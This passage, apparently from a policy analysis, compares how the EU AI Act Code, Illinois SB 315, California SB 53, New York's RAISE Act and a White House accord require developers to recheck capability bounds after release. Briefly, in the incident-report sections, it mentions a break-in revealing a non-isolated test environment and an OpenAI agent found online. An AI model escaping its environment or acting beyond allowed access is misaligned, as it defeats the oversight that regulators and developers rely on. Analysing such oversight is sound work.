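After release, signatories must gather information about the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" (affordances include the tools and computing power available to it). Because of the "and/or", a developer could argue that it meets this duty by collecting complaints and incident reports, which concern effects and provide little information about capabilities.

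Two other duties are closer to confirmatory monitoring. Developers must run "lighter-touch model evaluations" throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify, such as the end of a set period or a change in who can use the model. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. An independent evaluator could therefore disprove a bound that the developer had stopped checking.

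A developer must update its report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. It must update the report sooner if something materially undermines the justification, such as a serious incident, an increase in the computing power used for each answer, or new evidence that the original tests were misleading.

The six-month rule has exceptions. The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed", if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed. The exception for unchanged capabilities is the most troubling, because the Code does not explicitly require a new test before the developer claims that nothing has changed. A developer that has not tested its model for six months has no evidence of a change, and could use that lack of evidence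 to avoid renewing its justification.

The rule also covers only a developer's most capable models. At the pace of Anthropic's recent releases, a model can stop being one of them well before its first update is due. People may keep using it for years, with new tools, while the developer has no fixed date for reviewing the model's bound.

Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that this chapter of the Code went far beyond current industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if developers adopted it widely.

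### What the Commission can do about a missing check

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under Article 91 of the Act, it can request a developer's documentation and set a deadline. If the information is insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can request access to the model and its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

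The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates the detailed rules on these evaluations to 10 August 2026. Under the draft, access could extend to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers it runs on, according to the law firm CMS. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

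Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". That power does not expressly depend on an evaluation, so the Commission could argue that a missing test is reason enough to use it. The developer would presumably reply that nobody had shown any danger, and the wording does not settle this disagreement.

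The article also lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but not Article 55, which requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk. If a developer has not done an evaluation, the Commission may therefore find it easier to do one itself than to order the developer to do it.

The AI Office is in a better position than the NRC was at Davis-Besse, where nobody could examine the reactor head without shutting the plant down. It can test a model while the public continues to use it, so even if it needs evidence of danger before it can act, it can look for that evidence.

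### Illinois, California and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate passed it 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

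A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It does not have to show a regulator that the risk is acceptable.

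The developer must review its framework at least once a year and comply with it, but the Act sets no interval for retesting a released model. How much monitoring the law requires therefore depends largely on what the developer wrote in its framework. A developer that commits to a test every six months has to carry it out, but the Act does not require further tests from one that commits only to testing before release.

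A developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work as intended. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who checks compliance with the Act and not whether the model is safe. A similar audit at Palisades might have found every required document in order and missed the loss of boron from the fuel-pool panels.

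California's SB 53 was a model for the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. DLA Piper (2026) finds California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Act very similar apart from the audits. In all three states, developers must publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, and send officials their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). WXXI News reports that the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

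Incident reports are a weak substitute for checking a bound. Illinois gives developers 72 hours and the EU Code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but both periods start only when the developer learns of the problem. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January break-in, and neither deadline would have shortened that delay. The Illinois definition of a critical incident also mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it probably wouldn't cover a break-in that only showed a test environment was not isolated.

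Employees may notice such problems sooner. Illinois requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously within the company, with monthly updates on the company's response. Someone who had seen an OpenAI agent online in May 2026 could have used a channel like this. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

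Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, so a company that did not check a conservative assumption might be criticized for breaking its word but would face no legal penalty under it.

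Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and examine its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators who are present all year could notice an overdue test or an unexpected internet connection within days. METR had only ten business days with Opus 5.5. The value of the pledges will depend on what the evaluators can see, whether they choose their own tests, and whether they can report a problem to someone outside the company. The companies can also withdraw the pledges, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause development.

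The table compares the instruments.

| Instrument | Must the developer justify safety before release? | Must it check assumptions afterwards? | When must it renew the justification? | Can an authority stop a model because confirmation is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, following the Code | Yes, in a report that needs no approval | Yes, but the developer largely chooses how | Every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions | Possibly: the Commission can request restriction or recall |
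| EU AI Act, without the Code | It must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance | It must assess and mitigate risks | No fixed interval | As above |
| Illinois SB 315 | It publishes a summary of its risk assessments | Only as its framework provides | Yearly for the framework, with no interval for a model | No express power; civil penalties |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Much as in Illinois | Much as in Illinois, without an audit | Much as in Illinois | Civil penalties |
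| White House accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | No |

### A bound left unchecked for twelve months

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of €20 billion has signed the EU Code. In January 2028 it tests a new model on weapons-related tasks. As in the earlier example, the model scores 50 per cent, the developer adds 15 points to allow for better elicitation, and the dangerous level is 80 per cent. The developer releases the model in Europe and Illinois on 1 February. For the next year it neither retests the model nor releases a more capable one. In June, outside researchers publish a new harness that raises the model's score on a similar but harmless test by 35 points.

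| Date | EU, under the Code | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2028 | The AI Office has the Model Report, including the margin and the conditions that would undermine it | The developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
| June 2028 | The developer should update the report within a reasonable time if the harness materially undermines the justification | No new duty, unless the framework contains one |
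| 1 August 2028 | Six-month update due, unless an exception applies | No duty to renew the assessment |
| During 2028 | The AI Office can request information at any time | An auditor carries out the first annual audit |
| 1 February 2029 | The developer must assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it | By about now, the developer must have reviewed its framework |

In August, an EU official could ask why no update had arrived. The developer might answer that it hadn't altered the model, so its capabilities were unchanged. The official could point out that the Code lists access to additional tools as something that can change a model's capabilities, and separately requires an update when new developments cast serious doubt on earlier tests. The official could then request the original results, the elicitation methods and any monitoring records. The Code also entitles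 the AI Office to ask for a large random sample of the model's test answers.

If the records showed that nobody had repeated the test, the AI Office could repeat it with the new harness. A score of 85 per cent would be strong evidence of a serious concern, and the Commission could ask for stronger safeguards or a recall. A score of 60 per cent would suggest that the bound still held, but the developer might be held responsible for the missing monitoring anyway. The largest possible fine would be 3 per cent of €20 billion, or €600 million.

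The Illinois auditor could demand all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer had published. These should show the date of the only test. The Act does not mention access to the model itself, so the auditor probably could not insist on a new test. The timing of the audit also matters, because in March 2028 the existing test would be only two months old.

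If the framework had promised a test every six months and the developer missed one, an auditor who came later would have to report the deviation if it was material. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The state's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.01% of the developer's revenue. Wilson Sonsini notes that nobody else could sue under the Act. If the framework had promised no further tests, the auditor might well find that the developer had substantially complied.

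The attorney general could also act if the developer kept telling the public that the model could not do the dangerous tasks. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. After the new harness appeared in June, the developer would find it harder to defend its claim as reasonable without testing the model again.

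### Should developers carry the burden of proof?

The main argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they control the model, its test results and most records of its use. An outsider who doubts a capability bound therefore depends on them for data, as C-10 depended on NextEra at Seabrook. The burden also gives developers a reason to run tests, as it does for nuclear operators.

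Supporters of strict rules want evidence beyond the developer's own tests. In its comments on the draft EU evaluation rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, supported broad access for the Commission and called for rigorous, independent evaluations. These measures would address a weakness in both the Code and the state laws, under which developers still write much of the justification that officials or auditors read.

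The simplest objection to repeating evaluations every six months is the time and staff required. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations. A single team that spent 20 days on each of the four named risks would need 16 weeks per round, or 32 weeks a year for two full rounds. Separate teams could finish a round in four weeks, but the developer would need four times as many people. The usual burden is smaller, because developers can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, and rerunning a fixed set of automated tasks takes much less work than a new trial with human experts. The workload is a good reason to repeat only some evaluations every six months, but it doesn't justify going a year without repeating any.

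Measurement is a harder problem because nobody has a reliable test that shows a model cannot help with a new weapon. A law that demanded firm proof could block every capable model, or encourage developers to produce long documents full of tests they know they can pass. This objection applies mainly to a high standard of proof. Officials could accept moderate confidence and still count a missing test against the developer, but they would have to say what level of confidence they expect. Neither the Code nor the Illinois Act does so in numbers.

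Critics also worry that these duties favour large companies, because much of the cost does not depend on a company's size. A testing programme that costs €10 million a year would take 2 per cent of a company's revenue if it earned €500 million, but 0.05 per cent if it earned €20 billion. The Code allows small companies to write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help, but one of its exceptions may favour large companies. A developer can avoid outside evaluation by showing that a new model is similarly safe to a suitable reference model, but it must know the reference model in detail. Under the Code, a developer is presumed to have this knowledge of its own earlier models, but a newcomer has no earlier models to use.

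Illinois protects smaller companies with a revenue threshold, which reduces safety somewhat. A developer with $400 million in revenue could train a model just as capable as a larger rival's. It would have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it would not have to publish a risk assessment or hire an auditor. It could therefore rely on a capability bound without disclosing the bound to anyone.
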